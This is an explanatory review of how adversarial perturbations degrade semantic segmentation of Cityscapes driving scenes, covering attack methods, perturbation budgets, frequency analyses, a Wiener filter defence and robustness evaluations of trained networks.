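# How Adversarial Perturbations Degrade Semantic Segmentation of Driving Scenes: Edges, Textures and Scene Layout

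## What is an adversarial perturbation of a driving scene, and how is the damage measured?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class label, such as road, car or person, to every pixel of an image. In automated driving, it locates the road and other people in a camera frame. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the image, computed to make the network label pixels incorrectly. The change is often too faint for a person to notice, but it can make a large share of the labels wrong, even when the network does well on ordinary images. Other image networks have the same weakness.

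People often describe adversarial perturbations as damaging only edges and fine textures while leaving the overall layout of the scene (road below, buildings at the sides, sky above) intact. Whether this is right depends a good deal on how large the perturbation is, how the attacker computed it and which score is used to measure the damage.

### Labelling a street scene pixel by pixel

Most experiments on driving scenes use Cityscapes, a collection of street images that Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) presented in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*. They recorded the images from a moving vehicle in 50 cities, mostly in Germany, from spring to autumn, avoiding heavy rain and snow. Annotators labelled 5,000 frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels by hand, spending more than an hour and a half on each. Of these frames, 2,975 are for training and 500 for validation.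 The organisers withhold the labels of the remaining 1,525, so attack studies usually report results on the validation images. The evaluation covers 19 classes, and both training and scoring ignore pixels that the annotators marked "void". When two annotators independently labelled the same 30 images, they agreed on 96% of pixels, or 98% with void pixels excluded, which roughly limits how high any model can score.

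A typical segmentation network has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder passes the image through layers of learned filters that lower its resolution, producing a coarse grid of numbers with information about what is where. The decoder enlarges that grid to the size of the image. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) attacked an early network, FCN-8s. Its encoder is a converted image classifier, and its decoder mixes in finer features from earlier layers to place objects more exactly. In *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021) attacked ICNet, a faster network that runs three encoder branches on differently scaled copies of the image. Each branch shrinks its input eightfold before the decoder fuses their outputs.

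The network outputs 19 scores (logits) for each pixel, one per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A full Cityscapes frame has 2.1 million labels, computed from about 40 million scores. The logit margin of a pixel is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the label is wrong when the margin is below zero. The attacker therefore has to find a single change to the image that pushes the margin below zero at as many pixels as possible.

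### How small is small?

Write the image as a long list $x$ of brightness values, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), and the perturbed image as $x' = x + \delta$. The budget $\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation the attacker may use. Two ways of measuring size dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_j \delta_j^2}$$

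The l-infinity norm on the left is the largest change to any single value. The l-2 norm on the right is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most papers rescale this range to 0 to 1. An l-infinity budget of 1/255 therefore allows every value to change by up to one grey level. At 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction, and all six million values in a Cityscapes frame can change at once. An l-2 budget limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the same number allows very different attacks under the two norms. With an l-2 budget of 1 on the rescaled range, the attacker can take one colour value of one pixel from darkest to brightest, or shift all six million values by about a tenth of a grey level.

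Perturbation sizes vary widely between papers. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attacks Cityscapes networks with perturbations of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a benchmark covering 76 segmentation models, uses the customary 8/255, at which almost all the models failed so completely that they could not be compared. Perturbations called "small" in two different papers may therefore differ in size by a factor of 32.

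The size of a perturbation also has a practical lower limit. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that 8-bit images discard everything finer than 1/255 of the intensity range. Saving the frame as an ordinary image file would erase a change of a quarter of a grey level, so an attack of that size requires someone who can write directly to the network's numerical input. Results at such budgets reflect the network's sensitivity more than any practical threat.

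Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If the attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs while $\epsilon$ stays fixed. With 10,000 inputs, weights of size 0.1 and a budget of $\epsilon = 8/255$, the sum moves by about 31. If the attacker picked the signs at random, most of the shifts would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.3.

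An experiment on segmentation networks in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) supports this. Perturbing everyday photographs lowered one network's mIoU (a standard overlap score, defined below) from 65.49% to 4.09%. When the researchers randomly permuted each perturbation before adding it, the network scored 65.47%. The permuted perturbation contained the same values, so the harm came almost entirely from their arrangement rather than their size.

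### Computing the perturbation

The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow and colleagues called it the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's learned weights, $y$ for the correct labels, and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the predictions are bad. For each brightness value, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only whether that change is positive or negative, and each value then moves by the full budget in that direction.

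A gradient describes the loss only in the near neighbourhood of the image, and a step of eight grey levels may well overshoot it. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

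where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which clips every value back to within $\epsilon$ of the original. With a step of one grey level and a budget of eight, a value of 120 that the gradient keeps pushing upward reaches 128 after eight steps and stays there unless the sign flips. The number of steps varies: the SemSegBench evaluations use 20, Matyasko and colleagues 300.

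Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from as many as 100,000 random points around an image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. But their networks classified small images of digits and objects, with one label per image. A segmentation attack has to combine the losses of two million pixels into one number. The simplest way is to average them, but attacks designed for segmentation get much of their strength from weighting pixels unequally.

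### What the attacker aims at, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, while in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the label map the network should produce, substitutes it for $y$ and takes steps that decrease the loss instead of increasing it. Metzen and colleagues distinguished two kinds of target for segmentation. A static target is one fixed label map, which may come from a different street. A dynamic target is the network's own prediction for the frame with one class removed, such as pedestrians, and the gaps filled with the nearest remaining label.

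They pursued both aims with universal perturbations, each a single pattern that is computed once on many training images and added unchanged to new frames. On half-resolution Cityscapes images, a static-target pattern of at most 10 grey levels made the network label 91% of validation pixels as in the unrelated scene. At 2 grey levels, 61% matched, though some of those pixels would have matched without an attack because most street scenes have road at the bottom. The dynamic-target pattern, also limited to 10 grey levels, hid 92% of the pixels the network had labelled as pedestrian, while 86% of the background kept its label.

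In the dynamic result, the layout survived because the attacker's loss contained a term that rewarded an unchanged background. The result therefore cannot count as evidence that networks preserve layout under attack, and the static result, with the same network and budget, suggests the opposite.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the output, or must compute the perturbation on a substitute network and hope that it transfers. Transferred attacks are usually weaker, but they can still do severe damage. The best object classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks and 46% against white-box ones. When Metzen and colleagues took the static-target pattern computed on FCN-8s and added it to images for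 PSPNet, which has a different design, PSPNet's mIoU dropped from 75.8% to 8.8%. The output overlapped with the intended target by only 9.5%, so the pattern disrupted PSPNet's labels but mostly failed to produce the ones the attacker intended.

All of these attacks alter the digital image. Metzen and colleagues said that their method does not carry over directly to the physical world because it needs precise control of the network's digital input. Bär and colleagues suggested that images exchanged between vehicles could give an attacker that control.

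### Three things that "corrupted" can mean

The statement that a perturbation "corrupts edges and textures" has at least three readings, and each calls for its own evidence.

It may refer to the input image. The corruption is then $\delta$ itself, which is a few grey levels at most and may be concentrated along the outlines in the photograph or spread over smooth surfaces. The edges and textures of the street usually look intact to a person.

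"Perturbation" may refer to a change in the network's internal features, the grids of numbers its layers compute before producing the scores. Bär and colleagues cite earlier work which found that adversarial images produce noise-like patterns in these features. A faint change to the input can grow large as it passes through the layers, and it can spread beyond where it began.

It may instead refer to the label map and concern which pixels received a wrong class. These could form a ragged rim around a car, or cover the car and the road beneath it.

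None of the three implies another. For example, a perturbation concentrated on image edges could flip labels across the whole road, and one spread evenly over the frame could flip labels only at outlines. Benchmarks also often use the term "common corruptions" for blur, fog, sensor noise and similar effects, which, unlike adversarial perturbations, are not computed to cause errors.

### Scoring the label map

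The usual scores are all computed from the label map. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) separates two ways of using them. We can fix the perturbation budget and look for the worst score an attacker can cause, or fix the damage, such as pixel accuracy below a threshold, and look for the smallest budget that causes it. An attack can only bound either result from one side, because a better attack may find a more damaging or smaller perturbation, so a good score under a weak attack is poor evidence of robustness.

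Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labelled correctly, so it depends mostly on the large classes. If pedestrians cover 1% of an image and the network mislabels all of their pixels, accuracy falls by only one percentage point.

Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, gives each class equal weight. For one class,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the pixels correctly given that class, $FP$ those wrongly given it and $FN$ those of the class that received another label. The counts run over the whole evaluation set, and mIoU is the average over classes. Losing all pedestrians now costs up to one nineteenth of the total, about five points. Within a class, however, near and large objects still dominate, as Cordts and colleagues warned, so a distant pedestrian hardly registers. Nor does the average reveal whether a car became a truck or became road.

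Two control experiments by Cordts and colleagues help interpret mIoU after an attack. In the first, they shrank the correct label maps, enlarged them again, and scored them as predictions. The maps scored 90.7% when shrunk eightfold and 75.4% when shrunk 32-fold, so a network that scores in the seventies can still have the layout right but have lost fine detail. In the second, they predicted the most frequent training label at each position for every image, which scored 10.1%. An attacked network that scores 10.1% or lower does no better than this fixed prediction.

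The measured damage also depends on what the label map is compared with. The 86% of background preserved in Metzen's pedestrian attack was measured against the network's own prediction before the attack, errors included, so it is not an accuracy. Bär and colleagues report the mIoU under attack divided by the mIoU on clean images, which makes networks of different quality easier to compare but leaves out the absolute mIoU.

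Accuracy and mIoU don't show where errors occur, so researchers compute them within a band around object boundaries, known as a trimap. *Semantic Image Segmentation with Deep Convolutional Nets and Fully Connected CRFs* (2014) does this on everyday photographs, where the annotation already marks object borders as void. Cityscapes has no such border class, so the evaluation in *Guided Upsampling Network for Real-Time Semantic Segmentation* (2018) measures each pixel's distance to the nearest boundary in the correct label map and keeps the pixels below a threshold. Researchers can choose any width for the band, and *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes* (2016) varies it from 1 to 80 pixels. A trimap score leaves out every error beyond the band. It also falls when an attack changes the predicted labels across the entire image, so a low score shows special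 damage at boundaries only if interior pixels fared better, after allowing for how much worse the boundary pixels were before the attack.

Cheng, Girshick and colleagues (2021), in *Boundary IoU*, pointed out that IoU inside a trimap also favours predictions that spill over the true outline, because the band follows the correct mask alone. Their own measure takes the pixels of each mask, correct and predicted, that lie within a distance $d$ of that mask's outline, and computes the IoU of the two strips. For Cityscapes they recommend a $d$ of 0.5% of the image diagonal, about 11 pixels. If the correct mask is a disc and the prediction is a ring with the same outer edge and a width of $d$, Boundary IoU is perfect even though the middle is missing. It would therefore miss an attack that removed the middle of every car but left the rim, so Cheng and colleagues advise taking the lower of Boundary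 IoU and ordinary IoU.

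## What does the perturbation change in the image itself?

An l-infinity budget limits what an attacker can do to any outline in the photograph. Suppose the side of a car has a brightness of 120 and the road next to it 80, so the edge between them has a contrast of 40 grey levels. The attacker can darken the car by at most $\epsilon$ and brighten the road by at most $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon$ counted in grey levels, an edge of contrast $c$ therefore ends up with a contrast $c'$ in the range

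$$c - 2\epsilon \;\le\; c' \;\le\; c + 2\epsilon$$

A perturbation of 1/255 can remove at most 2 of the 40 levels of contrast at the car's edge, or 5%, and one of 8/255 can remove at most 16, or 40%. The attacker would need at least 20/255 to flatten the edge completely.

The grain of asphalt, by contrast, may amount to differences of only 2 or 3 levels between neighbouring pixels. At 1/255, an attacker can cancel a difference of 2 levels. At 8/255, the attacker can add a pattern with a contrast of 16 levels, five to eight times as strong as the asphalt's own texture.

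If a network loses the outline of a well-lit car at 1/255, the outline is still in the image, almost unchanged, and the failure lies in how the network processes it. The same is true at 8/255, though the perturbation can reduce the outline's contrast more. But a perturbation can remove faint edges from the image itself. A dark coat might differ from the dark hedge behind it by 6 levels, and a budget of 3/255 is enough to erase that difference.

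These figures are also upper limits, because an attack moves each value in whatever direction raises the loss, which may not flatten a nearby edge. Bär and colleagues give an example on a hand-picked Cityscapes frame, using a budget of 8/255 to push ICNet towards the class it had given the lowest probability. The perturbed frame looks almost the same as the original, but the label map changes drastically.

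### Reading an image as a sum of waves

The arithmetic gives the largest possible change at an edge, but not the pattern the attacker adds. Researchers often describe that pattern by its Fourier spectrum. Any image is a sum of striped waves that differ in stripe width, direction, strength and offset, and the spectrum plots the strength of each wave. Low frequencies are broad stripes, which carry gradual changes such as the one from bright sky to dark road. High frequencies are fine stripes, down to a single pixel wide, which carry details such as the grain of asphalt.

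A sharp edge contains waves of all spatial frequencies. The low frequencies make one side darker than the other, and the high ones make the transition abrupt, so "edge" and "high frequency" don't mean the same thing. A pattern that repeats every few pixels instead appears in the spectrum as separate, evenly spaced bright points.

### Grids and boxes

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, computed such spectra for two Cityscapes networks, ICNet (67.25% clean mIoU) and an FCN (48.48%). They used two targeted attacks (aimed at cars and at pedestrians), an untargeted attack that needs no training images, and an attack they call confusion-based. The budgets were 5/255 and 10/255, plus 40/255 for some attacks.

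In a single image, the attack on ICNet added a regular grid of peaks to the spectrum. The researchers averaged the spectra of the perturbations over all 2,975 Cityscapes training images. Averaging should weaken any pattern specific to one street, but the grid remained, and they report that practically every attacked image had the same one. The grid also remained when they changed the type of attack, the budget (from 5/255 to 20/255) or the number of steps (from 10 to 50). When they attacked the FCN, they found a box shape instead, which was also much the same across images and attacks.

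The two networks differ in many ways, so this comparison alone can't identify the cause. Kapoor and colleagues narrowed it down by changing only how ICNet resizes its data. The network uses bilinear interpolation at six places, and they substituted other interpolation methods there. The grid changed with the method and grew weaker as the interpolation became more advanced.

The gradient offers a plausible explanation. Suppose a layer shrinks the image by keeping every second pixel in each direction. The discarded pixels can't affect the output through that branch, so their gradient along it is zero, and the full gradient has a pattern that repeats every two pixels. The attacker builds the perturbation from that gradient, step by step. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, which softens the repetition but doesn't necessarily remove it. In *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling*,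 Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) found similar repeating peaks in the output of image-restoration networks under attack and traced them to the layers that enlarge the feature grids.

Part of the attacker's perturbation therefore comes from the network's resizing layers and depends little on the street scene. This part is regular, which a defence might be able to exploit.

### Filtering the pattern out

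Kapoor and colleagues used a Wiener filter, an old tool for removing noise from sound and images. It multiplies each wave in the image by a factor between 0 and 1. For wave $k$, let $|X_k|^2$ be its power in the clean image and $|R_k|^2$ its power in the perturbation. The factor is

$$G_k = \frac{|X_k|^2}{|X_k|^2 + |R_k|^2}$$

Where the image is nine times as powerful as the perturbation, the filter keeps 90% of the wave's strength. It keeps 50% where the two are equally powerful, and 10% where the perturbation is nine times as powerful as the image.

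In use, nobody has the clean image and the perturbation separately. The researchers therefore computed $G_k$ for every training image, where they had both, and averaged the results, first over images and then over six attacks, to get one fixed filter for all frames. This average can only work if the perturbation is strong at the same waves from one image to the next, as the grid and the box imply.

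The filter regained about 6 points of mIoU on ICNet and 3 on the FCN, averaged over the attacks. It lowered mIoU on clean images by half a point. A filter computed from one attack alone, a momentum version of the fast gradient sign method, regained slightly more against the whole set, 8 points on ICNet and 3.4 on the FCN. This is good evidence that the pattern doesn't depend much on the attack. Of five existing denoising methods, only non-local means, which averages similar patches of the image, came close on ICNet (5.8 points), but it regained just 0.6 on the FCN. JPEG compression, median blurring and the others barely helped. The filter also beat all five against an l-2 attack with a budget of 5,000 grey levels, or about 2 levels per value if spread evenly over the frame.

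In most of these tests, the attacker computed the perturbation on the network alone, before the filter was applied. A serious attacker would include the filter in the calculation. To simulate this, Kapoor and colleagues used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the defence as usual but substitutes a simple stand-in for the defence when computing the gradient. The combined filter still outperformed every other single method, and adding non-local means to it gave the best result.

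That test is rather limited. It used one attack, the momentum method, at one budget (10/255) with 20 steps. It ranks the filter against other denoisers, most of which had given little protection even against attackers who did not account for them. BPDA is also an odd choice, because it is designed for defences that are hard to differentiate. Apart from rounding to whole grey levels, a Wiener filter is a fixed linear operation, so an attacker could compute its exact gradient without an approximation.

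An attacker who knows the filter could also move the perturbation into frequencies that it lets through. These are mostly low frequencies, where street images themselves are strong. Researchers have long disagreed about how much damage a perturbation can do there.

### Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Many researchers have treated adversarial perturbations as essentially high-frequency noise. If that were right, blurring or compressing the image would be a sensible defence. This view also fits the claim that attacks damage fine texture and spare the layout. Nearly all the evidence comes from networks that give one label to a whole image, so applying it to segmentation requires some care.

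Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split small photographs from CIFAR-10 into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. They show eight cases in which the network misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks almost like the original, but correctly classified the high-frequency part, in which a person can hardly make anything out. A network that uses such detail is vulnerable to changes in it that nobody would notice. But when they smoothed the filters in the first layer to make the network less sensitive to fine detail, accuracy under a PGD attack at about 8/255 rose only from 0.3% to 8.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 63.1%.

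Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the change more directly in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*. They ran four attacks on 200 CIFAR-10 images and found that all four changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. However, they divided the change at each frequency by the strength of that frequency in the clean image. Natural images are weak at high frequencies, so the division inflates the result there. For example, a change of 1 is 1% of a wave of strength 100, but 50% of a wave of strength 2. Even a perturbation with the same strength at every frequency would look high-frequency on this measure.

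They also argue that an attacker who wants a small perturbation should avoid low frequencies, because they prove that the summed absolute change to the pixels is at least as large as the change in the lowest frequency. The inequality is correct, but it is no reason to prefer high frequencies, because it holds for every frequency. The change in each frequency is a sum of the same pixel changes, each multiplied by a factor of size one.

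*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) measured the perturbation without that division. For a normally trained classifier, PGD perturbations had roughly even strength across all frequencies. They were therefore much richer in high frequencies than natural images, which probably explains why the two sides could look at similar data and disagree. For an adversarially trained classifier (one trained on perturbed images), the perturbations shifted to low frequencies and resembled natural images.

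Yin and colleagues also added one wave at a time to the images. The ordinary classifier made many errors at all but the very lowest frequencies. They concluded that an attacker could easily find errors by searching low frequencies, and that JPEG compression and other ways of removing fine detail should not be expected to stop a determined attack. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) supports this for ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The best defences of the time were about as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended networks. A low-frequency attack is therefore the obvious next test for the Wiener filter.

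Later work found that the frequencies that matter most depend on the dataset. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) measured which frequencies of a PGD perturbation most affect a classifier's output. On CIFAR-10, these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. On ImageNet and a reduced version of it, they were low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. Much of the early evidence came from CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Cityscapes frames are, if anything, closer in size to ImageNet images, so there is little reason to expect the CIFAR-10 pattern in them.

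The network also matters. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that the perturbation's spectrum varies with both the dataset and the model's bias towards certain frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed all but the lowest frequencies from attacked images, then gradually restored the higher ones. In convolutional networks, the low frequencies of attacked and clean images had almost the same effect. Accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40% as detail returned, then fell to zero once the perturbation's higher frequencies were included. In vision transformers, a newer design that relates distant patches of the image directly, accuracy on attacked images was already 10 to 20 points lower than on clean ones at low frequencies.

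The perturbation's spectrum depends partly on the attack algorithm. Maiya and colleagues note that the sign function in l-infinity attacks turns part of any low-frequency signal into high frequencies, because it replaces a smooth wave with abrupt jumps between plus and minus. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) changes the compressed code of an image generator instead of the pixels, and its perturbations lie almost entirely at low frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) confined PGD to one frequency band at a time and attacked models that answer questions about images. At 8/255, the low-frequency version succeeded in 79% of cases and the high-frequency version in 82%.

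Two recent segmentation studies examine frequencies inside the network rather than attacks. Kashyap (2026), in *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, removed the fine detail from the internal features of trained medical networks. A convolutional network lost all of its overlap score on colonoscopy images but 9.4% on images of skin lesions, while a transformer lost 30.9% and 0.6%, respectively. How much a segmentation network needs fine detail therefore varies widely with the task and the network's design. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation*, found that accuracy on clean images falls as more of the features' power lies at frequencies too high for the next downsampling step to preserve. This is a correlation, and images full of fine detail may just be harder to label.

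Attacks on segmentation can work by distorting either the low or the high frequencies of an image. In three-dimensional medical scans, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Volumetric Medical Segmentation Models* (2024) attributes most of the damage from one frequency-based attack to its low-frequency part. *PB-UAP* (2024) describes a universal perturbation for semantic segmentation with a loss term that pushes the low frequencies of the attacked image away from those of the original, arguing that low frequencies hold most of the information about what each object is. *DarkSAM* (2024), an attack on a model that outlines whatever object a user indicates, instead distorts the high frequencies and keeps the low ones close to the original. *PB-UAP* and *DarkSAM* both credit their frequency terms with making the attack stronger, so a defence that filters only one band leaves the other open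 to attack.

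## Does the overall layout of the scene survive?

A perturbation that damages only edges and textures will make the outlines in the label map ragged and may erase poles and distant pedestrians, but the network will still label the road and sky correctly. For comparison, in two control experiments by Cordts and colleagues, correct labels without most of their fine detail scored 75.4% mIoU, and a fixed map that ignores the image scored 10.1%. A network that scores 69% on clean images might score around 50% after losing the same detail.

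### The damage as the budget grows

Matyasko and colleagues attacked two versions of PSPNet on Cityscapes with perturbation budgets of one grey level or less. One version was trained normally and the other with DDC-AT, a form of adversarial training in which perturbed images make up half of each batch. They ran six attacks for 300 steps each on the central part of every frame. The table gives the lowest accuracy and the lowest mIoU that any of the six attacks produced, so the two scores in a row can come from different attacks.

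| Budget | Ordinary training: accuracy (%) | Ordinary training: mIoU (%) | DDC-AT: accuracy (%) | DDC-AT: mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.3 | 68.6 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| 0.25/255 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 62.9 | 32.1 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| 1/255 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

A perturbation of a quarter of a grey level makes the network with ordinary training mislabel more than 93% of the pixels. Its mIoU falls to about half that of the fixed map, though the comparison is approximate because Cordts and colleagues scored that map on whole frames. At one grey level, almost no pixels keep their correct label, well below the roughly 5% that random guessing among 19 classes would get right.

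The largest regions of the label map lose their correct labels, although the photograph barely changes and even its fairly faint edges remain.

The DDC-AT network fails more gradually. At 0.25/255 it still labels 63% of the pixels correctly, which is the closest any row comes to the popular description of a damaged but recognisable scene. Even here the network has lost more than fine detail, since its mIoU of 32% is well below the roughly 50% that a loss of detail alone might leave. At 0.5/255, or half a grey level, three quarters of the pixels are wrong, so the layout partly survives only when the attack is too faint for an ordinary image file to store.

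The choice of attack matters almost as much as the perturbation budget. Plain PGD averages the loss over all pixels, including those that are already misclassified, which makes it less efficient. It left the ordinary network with 22.1% accuracy at 0.25/255. At 1/255 it left the DDC-AT network with 16.2%, six times as much as the strongest attack did. A researcher who ran only plain PGD would conclude that about a sixth of the scene survives, when nearly all of it can be lost.

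Other kinds of training can delay the collapse until much larger perturbations. Matyasko and colleagues also attacked networks that started from a robust image classifier. One labels everyday photographs from Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes and a background class. At budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 12/255, its accuracy fell from 92.7% to 88.7%, 72.8% and 30.7%, and its mIoU fell from 75.2% to 64.7%, 39.0% and 9.7%. A network of the same design for ADE20K, a collection of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, started at 70.5% accuracy and fell to 55.8%, 27.5% and 3.4% at the same budgets.

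At 4/255, both networks still label most of the image correctly, although the perturbation is at least four times as large as the one that made the DDC-AT network fail. But the datasets differ, and Matyasko and colleagues report no comparable network for Cityscapes. Pixel accuracy is also misleading on Pascal VOC because background covers about 74% of the pixels, so labelling every pixel "background" would beat the network's 72.8% at 8/255. The network's mIoU of 39.0% is better evidence that it still recognises objects, since an all-background map would score only about 3.5%.

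### Why early attacks left more of the scene standing

Arnab, Miksik and Torr published the first large comparison of segmentation networks under attack in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2018). They tested eight architectures on Pascal VOC and half-resolution Cityscapes images, with perturbation limits from 0.25/255 to 32/255. For each network, they reported IoU under attack as a share of IoU on clean images.

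Their main attacks were the single-step fast gradient sign method and an iterative attack that pushes each pixel towards the class the network considers least likely. The iterative attack moves each value by one grey level per step. With $\epsilon$ in grey levels, the number of steps is

$$n = \min\big(\epsilon + 4,\ \lceil 1.25\,\epsilon \rceil\big)$$

This gives 10 steps for a budget of 8, but only two for a budget of 1 and one for 0.25 or 0.5, so the iterative attack took very few steps at the budgets in the table above. Even so, every network lost at least 9% of its IoU at 0.25/255. The best 300-step attack of Matyasko and colleagues removed 93% of their ordinary PSPNet's mIoU at that budget. The 9% is the smallest loss across several networks and attacks, so typical results differ by less than these two figures do, but few-step attacks clearly understate the damage a perturbation of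 a quarter of a grey level can do.

Arnab and colleagues found that networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer, were more robust than plain chains of layers. The most robust was a version of DeepLab v2 that processes the image at three sizes and takes the most confident prediction at each pixel. They recommended such networks for safety-critical uses because of their "inherent robustness".

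Some of their other experiments suggest more caution. In one, they computed a perturbation of 8/255 for DeepLab v2 working on half-size photographs, then added it to the input of the same network working at full size. The full-size network kept all of its IoU. It kept only 15.5% of its IoU when they computed the perturbation at full size, and 16.8% when they computed it for three sizes at once. The segmentation can therefore survive an attack because the attacker computed the perturbation at the wrong scale.

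A network with a conditional random field, a processing stage that encourages nearby and similar-looking pixels to share a label, resisted untargeted attacks better than one without it. Stronger smoothing brought no further benefit, and Arnab and colleagues attributed the resistance to overconfidence rather than to smoothing that repaired scattered errors and so protected the layout. The stage raised the network's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, which shrinks the loss and weakens the gradient used to compute the attack. The attack worked better when they computed the perturbation on the network without this stage and then applied it to the full network.

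A single-step attack can also damage the layout. At 32/255, the fast gradient sign method reduced PSPNet's IoU to 2.5% of its clean value on Cityscapes, compared with 27.9% on Pascal VOC. With large perturbations on Cityscapes, it did more damage than the iterative attack. Arnab and colleagues had not expected this and suggested that the data might be responsible, since street scenes vary less than everyday photographs. However, a perturbation of 32 grey levels is plainly visible, so this result has little bearing on subtle attacks.

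Matyasko and colleagues blame early work, including a study by Arnab and colleagues, for the "mistaken belief" that segmentation networks resist attack better than image classifiers do. This is a little harsh, because Arnab and colleagues mostly compared segmentation networks with one another, and their figures show all of them failing badly at larger perturbation budgets. Their advice to trust particular architectures is weaker, because it rests on attacks with few steps.

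### Testing the robust models again

Several groups had published adversarially trained segmentation networks that seemed to resist attack while losing almost no accuracy on clean images. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, found this suspicious because image classifiers usually lose accuracy when trained to be robust. They assembled 22 supposedly robust models, attacked every image in ten different ways at 8/255, and counted only the most damaging result for each image. For Cityscapes, they used whole frames at half resolution.

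The DDC-AT version of PSPNet's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 0.01%. All the Cityscapes networks trained on equal parts perturbed and clean images ended at 0.04% or less. The ordinary PSPNet and DeepLabv3 networks both ended at 0.00%, so the architectures could not be ranked at this budget.

Halmosi and colleagues also looked for the smallest perturbation that would make at least 90% of the pixels wrong. It was about 0.25/255 for ordinary networks and about 0.5/255 for networks trained on the equal mixture. They call the difference practically insignificant because both thresholds are below the resolution of an ordinary image file. These results agree well with the table above, although the two groups used different attacks and different parts of the frame.

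Part of the robustness reported in the earlier evaluations came from the test procedure. The tests of DDC-AT and a similar method cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles, and averaged the predictions wherever tiles overlapped, which improves the label map. Halmosi and colleagues reproduced the published scores by following the original procedures, so the disagreement is about how to test the networks.

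The choice of attack made an even bigger difference. For the DDC-AT version of DeepLabv3, Halmosi and colleagues computed mIoU separately for each Cityscapes image and averaged the results, which gave 49.6% without an attack. A 2017 attack by Xie and colleagues, run with small steps, lowered this to 45.3%. One of the new attacks, which reduces the similarity between the network's scores and the correct labels, lowered it to 0.6%. Both attacks targeted the same network with the same budget of 8/255, so someone who tested only the older attack could have concluded that the scene survives.

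A few Cityscapes networks kept much of the scene. Halmosi and colleagues trained four networks only on perturbed images, and these still labelled 48% to 70% of pixels correctly at 8/255, but their mIoU was only 16% to 21%. The most accurate one labelled 69.8% of pixels correctly and had an mIoU of 20.3%. These two figures could occur together if, for example, five large classes kept an IoU of 77% each and the other fourteen vanished. Halmosi and colleagues do not give scores for each class, so this is only an illustration, but it fits the idea that the layout survives while smaller things are lost.

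Yet the attack does not explain all of the missing classes. On clean images, these four networks had an mIoU of only 31% to 35%, about half that of an ordinary network, with an accuracy of around 84%. Apparently, they missed many of the smaller classes even without the attack.

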